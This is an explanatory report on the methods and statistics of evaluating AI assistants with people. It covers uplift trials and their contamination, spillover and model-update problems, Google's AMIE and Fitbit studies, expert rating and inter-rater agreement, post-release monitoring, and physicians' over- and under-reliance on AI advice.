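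Besides random assignment, the inversion requires that assignment affect results only by changing whether people use AI. An extra hour of coaching for the assistant arm would violate this condition. There must also be nobody who would use AI only if told not to. One person's use must not affect anyone else's result, and use must mean the same thing in both arms. If people in the comparison arm who break the rules consult a chatbot briefly and gain only 5 points from it, the trial will show a difference of 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 points. Dividing that by the 0.5 difference in usage rates gives 13, which is too high.

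The calculation also depends on participants reporting their AI use honestly. If 30% of the comparison arm used AI but only 10% admit it, an investigator will divide 5 by 0.7 and report an effect of about 7 points instead of 10. Some of the practitioners therefore proposed an amnesty at the end of the study, letting participants admit to breaking the rules without losing their payment or facing any other penalty.

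Correcting the estimate doubles the width of the confidence interval along with the effect, so it does not recover the lost precision. When contamination halves the effect, a trial needs about four times as many people. If everyone follows the rules, investigators need about 385 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% correct. With the contamination above, the shares correct become 53% and 58%, and investigators need about 1,550 per arm.

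Preventing the comparison group from using AI is therefore worth some expense. The practitioners suggested lending participants locked-down laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and monitoring what the comparison group uses. Several thought it more important to give people a reason to comply than to rely on catching those who don't.

Some of their remedies remove people who break the rules, or exclude their data after an amnesty. This can distort the estimate more than the contamination does. Suppose the 30% who would use AI in either arm would get 64% right unaided, against 44% for everyone else. The whole group would then average 50% unaided. Dropping the rule-breakers leaves the comparison arm at 44%, while similar people remain in the assistant arm and help raise it to 58%. The gap becomes 14 points, when the true effect is 10. Reporting the inverted estimate alongside the intention-to-treat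 result avoids this error.

Sharing between participants, which researchers call spillover, is harder to detect. A student with an assistant may pass an answer or a method to a friend without one. Whether the advice is good or bad, sharing it makes the two groups' results more alike, so the measured benefit or harm shrinks. The practitioners worried most about classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people naturally talk. They suggested recruiting participants from different places or scheduling the two groups at different times.

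Spillover can also exaggerate a benefit if the arms compete for something scarce. If programmers with AI submit far more code, reviewers may take longer to reach the work of programmers without it. The comparison group then does worse than it would have if nobody had AI. Randomising tasks allows another kind of spillover, because a developer might learn something about a project during an AI-assisted task and use it in the next unaided one.

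Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off between control and realism. A two-hour supervised session gives participants little chance to cheat or share, but it doesn't show much about how people use an assistant over months of ordinary work.

### Expectations, skill and changing models

Participants know whether they have the assistant, because no placebo can hide it from them as a dummy pill can in a drug trial. People who expect AI to help may try harder when they have it, and people who are disappointed to go without it may give up sooner. Both reactions exaggerate the benefit. A study can also understate the benefit if the comparison group works harder to prove that it can manage alone.

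In METR's first trial, the developers expected AI to save time and reported their own times, so any wishful reporting should have made AI look faster. Yet the times they reported were longer with AI, which wishful reporting would not explain. Expectation could still have contributed to the slowdown by leading developers to persist with AI on tasks they would have finished sooner by hand.

Investigators can reduce part of the problem by not telling the people who grade the work or analyse the data which arm each participant was in. They can also give both arms a chatbot, as Google did in its trial on preparing for appointments. According to Paskov and colleagues, investigators must also decide whether the estimate should include the effect of participants' expectations. An employer deciding whether to buy an assistant may want to include it, because staff will bring the same hopes to their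 work. A study of the model's own contribution should try to remove it.

Participants' skill with AI affects the size of an effect and how far it extends. One practitioner predicted that complete novices would show little uplift but might do much better after six months of learning to use the tools. If more of the skilled users are assigned to the assistant arm, the measured benefit will be too high. If more are assigned to the comparison arm and cheat by using AI, it will be too low.

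The practitioners recommended measuring this skill during recruitment and stratifying by it. For example, investigators can randomise beginners and regular users separately so that both arms have similar numbers of each. Stratifying also makes it easier to report the effect for each group, though small groups give imprecise estimates. Some investigators train everyone first. Their results then apply to people with training, which makes them more useful to a company that will train its staff than for a public launch.

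Models also change during a study, sometimes without notice. While one practitioner's team was planning a cybersecurity study, the same publicly available model began refusing more requests, and the team lost access to the earlier version. An update that adds refusals lowers the measured effect, and one that improves the answers raises it. If half of the participants use a version that raises scores by 4 points and half use one that raises them by 12, the measured effect will be 8 points, which is wrong for both versions.

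An update does less damage if it reaches everyone at once, because the arms remain comparable as long as they run over the same dates. The result then applies to access to a product that changed during that period. Long studies are at greater risk than short ones.

The best protection is to keep a numbered version of the model, its hidden instructions and its safety filters unchanged throughout the study, which requires the developer's cooperation. Developers could also give researchers secure access to older versions without releasing them publicly. Results from a frozen model are easier to interpret but go out of date sooner, and repeating the trial with the next model means recruiting new people.

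Secrecy makes many of these faults hard for outsiders to see. Three of the 16 studies were unlikely ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons. One practitioner complained that the documents companies publish with their models often omit how long participants in an uplift study had, such as a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in detail. Without these details, readers cannot judge how much contamination or learning to expect.

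### Designs that ask less of the comparison group

If too few people will work without AI, paying more or asking for less time may bring some of them back. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher rates of pay. It also suggests that future surveys on the value of AI tools give respondents a chance of losing access for a month, so that their answers about what they would sacrifice have consequences. If too few people still agree to work without AI, investigators have to change what they randomise.

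**Randomising people** means assigning each participant to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers know before they submit a task whether they can use AI, so they have less reason to withhold tasks. They can also adapt how they work to the tools they have. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, because going without AI for an entire study is a larger sacrifice than giving it up for half of one's tasks.

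The design also has less power, because differences between people no longer cancel out. METR's second trial had about 14 tasks per developer. If 30% of the variation in task time came from differences between developers, 800 tasks in a trial that randomised people would give about as much information as 160 independent ones.

**Fixed tasks** prevent participants from holding back the work they most want help with, because everyone is given the same task. Graders can also compare the results directly. But the investigators choose the task, and they may unintentionally pick one that favours the AI. Becker and colleagues describe a trial by Peng and colleagues, which found that AI made programmers 56% faster at building a very basic web server. That task is unlike most professional work, and models had probably seen many similar examples in training.

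Setting a fixed task does not make people willing to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot from November 2026, avoids this problem by giving everyone an assistant. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains the model further for a particular purpose. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

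Hours of work are an attractive endpoint because they mean the same thing whichever model a person uses. The result is a marginal effect on one task, and the note has had less review than METR's full research reports. The design could still track progress from model to model long after researchers can no longer recruit a no-AI group.

A **staggered roll-out**, in which a company launches an assistant to some users before others, can measure the assistant's effect on outcomes as well as displacement. People still waiting for the assistant form the comparison group, so nobody has to give up a tool they already have. The participants are real users, which avoids the compromises of recruitment; one practitioner had studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. The roll-out is a randomised trial if the company draws the order by lot. If the company instead starts with its best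 customers or largest cities, existing differences between the groups may be mistaken for effects of the assistant.

A roll-out can only measure effects that appear before the waiting group gets access. People in that group can also use a rival product while they wait, which brings the result closer to a marginal effect.

**Randomised encouragement** leaves everyone free to use AI or not. Investigators offer a random half of the participants a free subscription, a reminder or some training, then compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other. Keen users have no reason to refuse to take part, since nobody has to stop using AI. The dilution formula then gives the effect on people whose use the encouragement changed.

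Encouraging people to use the assistant, rather than assigning them to use it, greatly reduces precision. If encouragement raises use from 50% to 65%, a true effect of 10 points produces a difference of only 1.5 points between the groups. Detecting it would take about 17,000 people per arm, compared with about 385 in a trial with perfect compliance. The encouragement must also affect outcomes only by changing use of the assistant, which is doubtful for training that teaches people to break a problem into steps.

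Encouragement would not solve METR's recruitment problem either. An encouragement trial could enrol developers who insist on using AI, but they would use it in either group and so contribute nothing to the estimate. Measuring what AI does for them would require a design that persuades some of them to stop using it.

### Estimating the work that nobody did

Some researchers propose dropping the no-AI group and estimating its results. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests a collection of about 50 tasks, each with an estimate of how long an unaided person would take. One example is writing a simple JavaScript interpreter, which might take 80 hours. Engineers would then do the tasks with the latest AI. If they averaged an hour per task, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as cybersecurity.

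The weakness is that the 80 hours is an estimate. If the true figure is 40, the reported speed-up is twice what it should be, and METR's first trial showed that skilled people can misjudge such times badly. The error matters less when comparing models. If engineers finish in two hours with one model and one hour with the next, they work twice as fast with the second, however long the task would take unaided.

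Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has used language models to judge how long engineers would have taken to produce existing code without AI. It treats the time savings as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. In a METR research note, Amy Deng looked for a similar upper bound in 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with the coding assistant Claude Code.

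In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR separates three gains: on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days. The time saved is large, but the gain in value is small if the project hardly needed the chart.

Answers to METR's survey fit this distinction. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so self-selection may have inflated both figures. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may do different work from the others, but METR leans weakly towards the explanation that knowing about the first trial made their answers more accurate.

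## Stages of evaluation, from expert review to randomised trial

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and an untested assistant could harm the participants. A careful developer therefore starts with tests that need no users and brings people in gradually.

| Stage | Who takes part | Main measures | Reasons to stop | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model alone | No users | Correct answers to fixed questions; harmful replies to hostile prompts | A score below a preset threshold, or a dangerous failure | What people would ask, believe or do |
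| Expert rating | Specialists, generalists and automated raters | Accuracy, likely harm and usefulness of written answers | Too many answers that raters consider harmful | Whether users would understand or follow the answers |
| Simulated users | Actors, or models playing users | Questions asked, conclusions reached, manner | Missed warning signs or unsafe advice | How real users describe problems and react |
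| Supervised first use | A few real users, with a professional watching | Completed sessions, interventions, errors, satisfaction | A serious event, or faults in the first few cases | Benefit, rare harms, and safety without the supervisor |
| Randomised trial | Real users, assigned by chance | Difference between arms in a chosen endpoint | Clear harm in the assistant arm | Very rare or late harms; effects of later versions |
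| Monitoring after release | Everyone who uses the product | Incidents, complaints, changes in use and in answers | A serious failure that calls for a fix or withdrawal | What would have happened without the assistant |

In practice the stages overlap. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a framework written mostly by Google staff. Multiple-choice tests, automated ratings and expert reviews recur while a company develops a model, builds a product on it and monitors that product after release. They advise clinical and development teams to set each product's passing thresholds according to its risks. That is sensible, because a poor answer about sleep tracking matters less than a missed heart attack. But it also lets developers choose the standard for their own products, so a threshold means little unless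 they publish it before they have the results.

### How experts rate an assistant's answers

Expert rating starts with a rubric, a list of questions with definitions and examples for each possible answer. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes the rubric that Google used for an experimental chatbot in its Fitbit app that answered questions about the user's sleep, exercise and heart rate. To rate safety, clinical raters assumed that the user would believe the answer and act on it. They then judged the severity and likelihood of any harm and combined the two into an overall rating from "innocuous" to "severely harmful".

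This assumption makes ratings easier to compare, but it leaves out the behaviour that a study with people would measure. A real user might ignore a dangerous suggestion or misread a safe one.

Google divided the work among three kinds of rater:

- **Specialists.** Fifteen physicians and scientists judged potential harm and whether medical claims matched the scientific consensus.
- **Generalists.** Eighteen people without clinical roles judged whether answers were helpful, relevant, personal and free of plain factual errors. They stood in for ordinary users, but all were aged 20 to 40 and had a degree, so they may have found answers clear that would confuse an older or less educated patient.
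- **Automated raters.** Language models applied the same kind of rubric at a much larger scale. The question sets for human raters had about 400 entries, while the set of hostile prompts, which are unpleasant to read and which automated raters usually score, had 19,490.

Automated raters are poor at predicting whether people will like or use a product. They also tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers from models like themselves, so Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a judge from a different model family. The Fitbit team, however, used a Gemini model to judge a chatbot also built on Gemini.

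Raters should not know who or what produced an answer, and this is hard to arrange. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's experimental medical chatbot, AMIE, with the primary care clinicians who saw the same 98 patients. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length. They also used a language model to put both sets of management plans into the same format. Three physicians then rated each case.

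The researchers report that raters correctly guessed which output came from AMIE in 59% of cases, but raters made a guess in only 84%. About 70% of their guesses were therefore right, compared with the 50% expected from chance, so the blinding was only partly successful. All eight physicians on the rating panel were also co-authors.

The next step is to measure how far raters agree. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians commonly diverge by 30–40% or more on a rating task. Simple agreement can also look better than it is when problems are rare. Suppose two doctors each judge 100 answers and each marks 10 as unsafe, but they have only two of these in common. They agree on 84 answers, two unsafe and 82 safe. If each had picked 10 answers at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

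κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two doctors barely agree about what is unsafe.

Winslow and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, to test ways of improving agreement among generalists. Median alpha was 0.05 without detailed guidelines and 0.75 with them. In a second experiment, it was 0.22 for raters with guidelines alone, 0.32 for those who also received definitions and labelled examples, and 0.80 for those who also practised with immediate feedback. The results support training raters, but they are weak evidence of how much each part of the training adds, because agreement with guidelines alone differed so much between the experiments and the second was based on only 15 values. Practice with feedback may also teach raters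 to agree with their trainers even when the trainers are wrong.

Raters then have to settle their remaining disagreements, a step known as adjudication. The Fitbit project's clinical raters discussed their disagreements live. In the AMIE study, two physicians separately scored how well AMIE's diagnoses matched the final diagnosis, then discussed the cases where their scores differed.

To compare AMIE with the clinicians, the researchers instead used the median of the three ratings. This limits the influence of a single outlying rating, but it can also hide a problem that only one rater noticed. If two physicians consider a plan safe and the third sees a dangerous drug interaction, the median rating is "safe". A safety review should therefore also report how often at least one rater saw a serious problem.

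### AMIE from actors to patients

Google first tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in simulated consultations modelled on medical schools' practical exams. Actors played patients and exchanged text messages with either AMIE or a primary care doctor. AMIE matched the doctors and in some respects did better. However, doctors rarely work entirely by text, so the format took away part of their usual advantage. Results from simulated patients can also be misleading, and in the Oxford trial on medical scenarios they did not predict how real users would fare.

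The first study with real patients took place between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE from home up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received a transcript and a summary.

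AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers kept for later rating and did not show to patients or clinicians. This part of the study resembled silent deployment, in which a model runs on current cases but nobody acts on its output. McKinney and colleagues place silent deployment between tests on past data and randomised trials.

A physician watched every chat through a shared screen. Seven physicians took turns in this role, with instructions to interrupt if they saw any of the following:

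- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or others
- significant distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop.

After each chat, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review all the data, then continued without changing the protocol.

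Of the 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 of those attended their appointment. No physician had to stop a conversation. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the supervising physicians noted one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and clarified clinical information in five cases. The Lancet published the study on 8 October 2026, according to Libnanews.

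The March preprint by Brodeur and colleagues counted only three remarks by supervisors: one to check symptoms and rule out an emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The number of patients had not changed, so the higher count probably reflects different rules for what to include. Such counts are hard to compare between studies unless researchers define them in advance.

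Patients rated AMIE less highly than actors had in earlier studies, particularly on trust. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Physicians who read the transcripts also rated it higher than patients did on all four questions both groups answered, including one on empathy. Neither actors nor experts were a reliable substitute for patients, even on questions about the conversation itself.

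### What zero stops in 98 conversations can prove

If the true rate of stops is p per conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with zero stops is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This approximation is called the rule of three, and for the 98 patients in the analysis it gives 3/98, or about 3%. If AMIE had chatted with the patients at all 1,452 urgent visits scheduled at the practice during the study, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stops. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of no stops among 98 patients.

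The limit is higher for each version of AMIE considered separately. The system became slow, so after 50 conversations the researchers replaced its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, but zero stops in about 50 conversations is compatible with a stop rate of up to about 6% for either model.

The rule of three also covers only events that somebody counted. If supervising physicians recognised only half of the conversations they should have stopped, the 3% limit on stops would mean that up to 6% of conversations should have been stopped. Some harm may appear only after the chat has ended. After one conversation that no physician had stopped, a clinician reported that AMIE's preparation had been somewhat harmful because its mention of lymphoma, a cancer, seemed to have made the patient more anxious.

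The physicians' corrections better indicate what might go wrong without a supervisor. If the hallucination and the five clarifications occurred in six different conversations, physicians corrected or added something in 6% of conversations (confidence interval roughly 3% to 13%). Most of these interventions may have made no difference, but a patient chatting with the AI unsupervised would not have had them.

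The study also left out many of the riskiest cases. The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Even so, during the chat two participants turned out to have concerns about pregnancy or mental health that did not match the recorded reason for their visit. An open release would routinely include such people. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer and were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

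Ruling out rare events requires many more conversations. Zero stops in 3,000 conversations would put the upper limit at one in 1,000, and zero in 30,000 would put it at one in 10,000. Automated tests can reach such numbers cheaply. If none of the 19,490 hostile prompts in Google's Fitbit set had produced a harmful answer, the limit would have been about one in 6,500. That limit would apply only to prompts like those in the set, and only if the automated rater recognised every harmful answer.

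### Why the Boston study cannot show benefit

AMIE's developers hope it will do more than converse safely with patients. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) write that systems like AMIE could widen access to medical expertise and give physicians back time with their patients. The Boston study could not test either claim because every participant used AMIE. It observed Y(with) for each patient but had no comparison group for estimating Y(without).

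The most quoted evidence of benefit is that clinicians found AMIE helpful in 75% of cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* and Libnanews give the numbers behind this figure.

| Step | Visits | Share of the 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient chatted with AMIE and attended the appointment | 98 | 100% |
| Clinician returned the questionnaire | 60 | 61% |
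| Clinician had read AMIE's report beforehand | 44 | 45% |
| Clinician found it helpful for preparation | 33 | 34% |
| Clinician thought it might have changed their approach | 25 | 26% |

The 75% is 33 of 44, with a confidence interval of about 61% to 85%. The clinicians who did not reply may have found the report useful or may never have opened it. The clinicians who found it useful were comparing it with their own idea of an unprepared visit, and might have said the same of a paper form on which the patient had described the problem at length. A change of approach can also be for the worse.

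Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat, but that comparison has a similar weakness. Patients completed the second questionnaire after a physician had reviewed the conversation with them and corrected its errors. The improvement therefore reflects both AMIE and a personal talk with a doctor, which few users of a released product would get.

AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 73 cases (about 75%) and came first in 55 (56%). Researchers took the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks after the visit. In 52 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed it, so it often rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions. If those suggestions influenced the clinician, AMIE's list would match the final diagnosis more often than it otherwise would. AMIE did somewhat better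 in these 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant, so it does not establish such an influence.

Physicians rated the diagnoses and plans of AMIE and of clinicians, but the clinicians had more information. They could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's own report, so the comparison was between the AI alone and a person with the AI. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of plans, but they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The study did not define in advance how small a difference would be negligible, so the lack of a significant difference in safety does not show that the plans were equally safe.

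Google's next step is a randomised trial of AMIE across the United States. To show what the conversation adds, the trial will need a group that prepares without a chatbot, which Google's trial on preparing for appointments lacked. It could also track patients' outcomes, as a trial in Kenya has done. If physicians still watch every chat and correct mistakes, the results will apply only to AMIE with that supervision.

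### The comparison with drug trials

New drugs also pass through stages. After laboratory and animal tests, a phase 1 trial gives the drug to a few dozen people to check its safety and find a suitable dose. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. Phase 4 follows patients after regulators approve the drug, because even a large trial can miss rare side effects. If 1,500 people take a drug in phase 3 and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be one in 500.

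The Boston study most resembles a phase 1 trial. It was small and closely supervised, and it had no comparison group. Its registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, classes it as an observational cohort study. The study limited what AMIE could tell patients, which was a little like starting a drug at a low dose. A later study could also show patients the management plan, as a drug trial raises the dose once the lower one seems safe.

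For general assistants the order is largely reversed. Drug companies normally cannot sell a new drug until regulators have reviewed its trials, but by March 2026 about a third of American adults had already used chatbots for health information. Most of those chatbots had reached the public without a randomised trial of their effect on health. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose regulators have not approved, which is called off-label use. Medical use of a general chatbot goes further, because regulators have usually not approved the chatbot for any medical purpose.

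Waiting for trials of every use is unrealistic because a general assistant has no fixed list of uses. Waiting would also disadvantage people who have no doctor to ask. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend choosing a few important situations, such as a member of the public checking symptoms, and mapping out who the users are, what they want and what could go wrong, under likely misuse as well as intended use. This gives developers a starting point but does not specify which situations need a randomised trial. The strongest candidates are those where users are unlikely to notice errors that could cause serious harm.

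The other difference is that a tablet in phase 3 contains the same active ingredient as the tablet sold years later, whereas an AI model may be replaced during a study or before its results are published. The Boston researchers changed models halfway through their eight-month study. The Lancet published the results almost a year after the last patient took part, and by then Google was issuing a safety report on Gemini 4.

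A trial can still be useful after the model changes. Findings about whether patients will finish a long chat, or whether clinicians read the report, depend less on the model than findings about accuracy do. Developers can repeat expert rating and simulated consultations for each version, using the same cases and rubric, and compare the scores with those of the version in the trial. If the scores are similar, the trial result is still a reasonable guide, although the AMIE ratings show that such scores can miss what matters to patients. For a major change, developers could randomly assign users to the old or new version.

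### Reporting standards

Readers can judge whether a result applies to the product in front of them only if researchers describe what they tested. Three checklists cover clinical studies of AI:

- **SPIRIT-AI** covers the protocol, which investigators write before a trial.
- **CONSORT-AI** covers the report of a finished randomised trial.
- **DECIDE-AI**, from 2022, covers small early studies in real clinics. It asks how people used the system and what errors occurred, as well as how accurate it was.

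DECIDE-AI was designed for studies like the Boston one, but the preprint follows TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for language model studies that covers many designs and tasks.

Trials often omit details that these checklists cover. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) examined 19 published trials and 21 protocols from searches up to November 2024. The trials adequately reported 65% of the 14 CONSORT-AI items that concern AI. All 19 reported what the AI was for, but only 12 reported which version they used.

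Only two trials reported an analysis of the AI's errors or justified not doing one, and only two explained how they handled poor or missing input, which for a chatbot includes a vague or misleading description of symptoms. Some investigators may have done this work and left it out of the paper. But only five of the 21 protocols included a plan for error analysis or justified having none, so many trials may have had no such analysis to report.

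Meeting a checklist does not fix flaws in a study's design. A report on the Boston study could satisfy every item, and the study would still have no comparison group. But stating the model version takes only one line, and without it readers cannot tell whether a trial's result applies to the model now on sale.

### Monitoring after release

Some problems appear only when many people use a product in their own ways. Google released the Fitbit chatbot as an opt-in experiment, and about 13,300 people tried it over five months. Many said they did not know what to ask. Others wanted answers about data the chatbot could not read, or complained that it told them things they already knew. Earlier tests had not shown these problems, partly because the evaluators had supplied the questions. Winslow and colleagues used the feedback to build an expanded version that could remember past conversations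 and suggest follow-up questions.

These users had volunteered, and all had access to the chatbot, so the release showed what they disliked but not whether the chatbot improved their health. Staggering the release in random order could have measured that.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues divide monitoring between developers, who track the system's stability and changes in its answers, and the organisations that adopt it, which watch for effects on safety and on how people work. Users may also begin to ask different questions or trust the answers more as they gain experience. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend regular checks and warn that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough.

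Suppose people have a million conversations a month with an assistant, and one in 10,000 contains a dangerous error. If users notice and report 5% of those 100 errors, the company receives five complaints. It would receive the same number if there were only five errors and users reported all of them.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations avoids this ambiguity, because the reviewers know how many they have read. But by the rule of three, they would need to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one such error. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest having automated checks clear low-risk answers and send doubtful ones to clinicians. This makes the work manageable, but clinicians also need to read a sample of the cleared answers to learn what the checks miss.

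Conversations also end before their consequences appear. A transcript may show that an assistant told someone to see a doctor, but not whether they went or what the doctor found. Monitoring could extend to health outcomes, but the company usually holds the conversations while hospitals and insurers hold the medical records. Even complete linked records would not show what would have happened without the assistant, since many people consult one because they are already ill, and some of them would have got worse anyway.

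## Professionals using an assistant

A skilled professional with a good assistant may do worse than the better of the two would alone. The professional would do at least as well by accepting the assistant's answer whenever it was right and keeping their own whenever it was wrong. But nothing marks the advice as right or wrong, and people tend to need it most when they are least able to judge it. Researchers call rejecting right advice under-reliance, which forgoes the assistant's help, and accepting wrong advice over-reliance, which can leave a professional worse off than with no help.

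### The arithmetic of reliance

If a is the assistant's accuracy, meaning the share of cases in which its advice is right, then

net gain = a × (gain when the advice is right) − (1 − a) × (loss when it is wrong).

The gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice are both relative to how the same people would do on the same cases unaided. Suppose an assistant is right 86% of the time, right advice raises a group's accuracy by 20 points, and wrong advice lowers it by 30. The net gain is 0.86 × 20 − 0.14 × 30 = 17.2 − 4.2 = 13 points.

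The break-even accuracy, at which gains and losses cancel out, is loss / (gain + loss), or 30 / 50 = 0.60. With an assistant less accurate than that, this group would do better alone.

Skilled people benefit less from an assistant and risk more by using one. A specialist who is right 90% of the time unaided makes few errors for the assistant to correct and has many right answers that wrong advice could change. If right advice adds only 5 points and wrong advice still subtracts 30, the assistant that added 13 points for the first group adds 0.1 for the specialist.

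The formula describes how people rely on an assistant now. Someone who notices the assistant making several mistakes will probably trust it less, which reduces both the gain and the loss.

### False reliance in dermatology

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both the benefit and the risk of using an assistant. They built CORA, which searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and shows the passages behind its answer. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can download and run on its own computers.

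The participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries who treated skin conditions. Twenty had at least ten years' experience after training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. This produced 736 pairs of decisions.

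The wrong advice came from CORA's own mistakes, not from errors planted by the researchers. The invitations did not mention these mistakes, and nobody pointed them out to the physicians. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts can be split by whether CORA was right.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the advice | 473 (73.4%) | 48 (52.2%) |
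| Physician right afterwards | 577 (89.6%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Change | +104 (+16.1 points) | −17 (−18.5 points) |

At 87.5% accuracy, the formula gives 0.875 × 16.1 − 0.125 × 18.5 = 11.8 points, which matches the overall improvement. The break-even accuracy is about 53%.

The physicians still did worse than CORA, which was right in 87.5% of these decisions. If they had always known when to trust it, they would have been right in 94%, because the physician and CORA were both wrong in only 44 cases. The other 84 errors were avoidable. In 61 of them the physician rejected correct advice, and in 17 the physician gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong. In the remaining six, the physician gave up a correct answer even though CORA's advice matched it.

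Physicians therefore lost more than three times as many correct answers through under-reliance as through over-reliance. They accepted 64.3% of the right advice that could have corrected them and resisted 64.6% of the wrong advice that could have misled them. But CORA was usually right, so they had far more opportunities to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. A physician who ignores good advice is no worse off than without the assistant, whereas one who follows bad advice makes a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

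Whether the citations helped is unclear, because every physician saw them. What the study does show is that physicians relied on CORA much more when they thought a source supported its answer:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: accepted the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

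Apparent support was a useful signal, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But when CORA was wrong, apparent support made its answer much harder to reject. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease can make an answer look proven even when the passage does not establish it.

The rate at which physicians resisted CORA's errors when the sources seemed to support them comes from only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so it is also unclear whether the sources persuaded them or whether those already persuaded read the sources more generously. A better test would randomly pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, sources that merely share their topic, or no sources.

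The study had no control group either, so some of the improvement could have come from physicians taking a second look at the questions. That effect was probably small, since physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong answers on questions that CORA also got wrong, although its wrong advice may have discouraged them from changing those answers. A bigger concern is that the questions came from the 45% of a larger set for which CORA's search had found enough evidence. Its accuracy, and therefore the net gain, would probably be lower on questions chosen without that filter.

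### Planted errors

An assistant's natural errors are hard to study because a good assistant makes few of them, and they tend to fall on hard questions. The dermatology physicians, working without help, were right 52% of the time on the questions CORA got wrong and 73% of the time on the rest. In a planted-error design, investigators insert wrong advice into cases they choose, so they can compare people who receive right and wrong advice on the same case.

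*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a well-known study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

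Training in using AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

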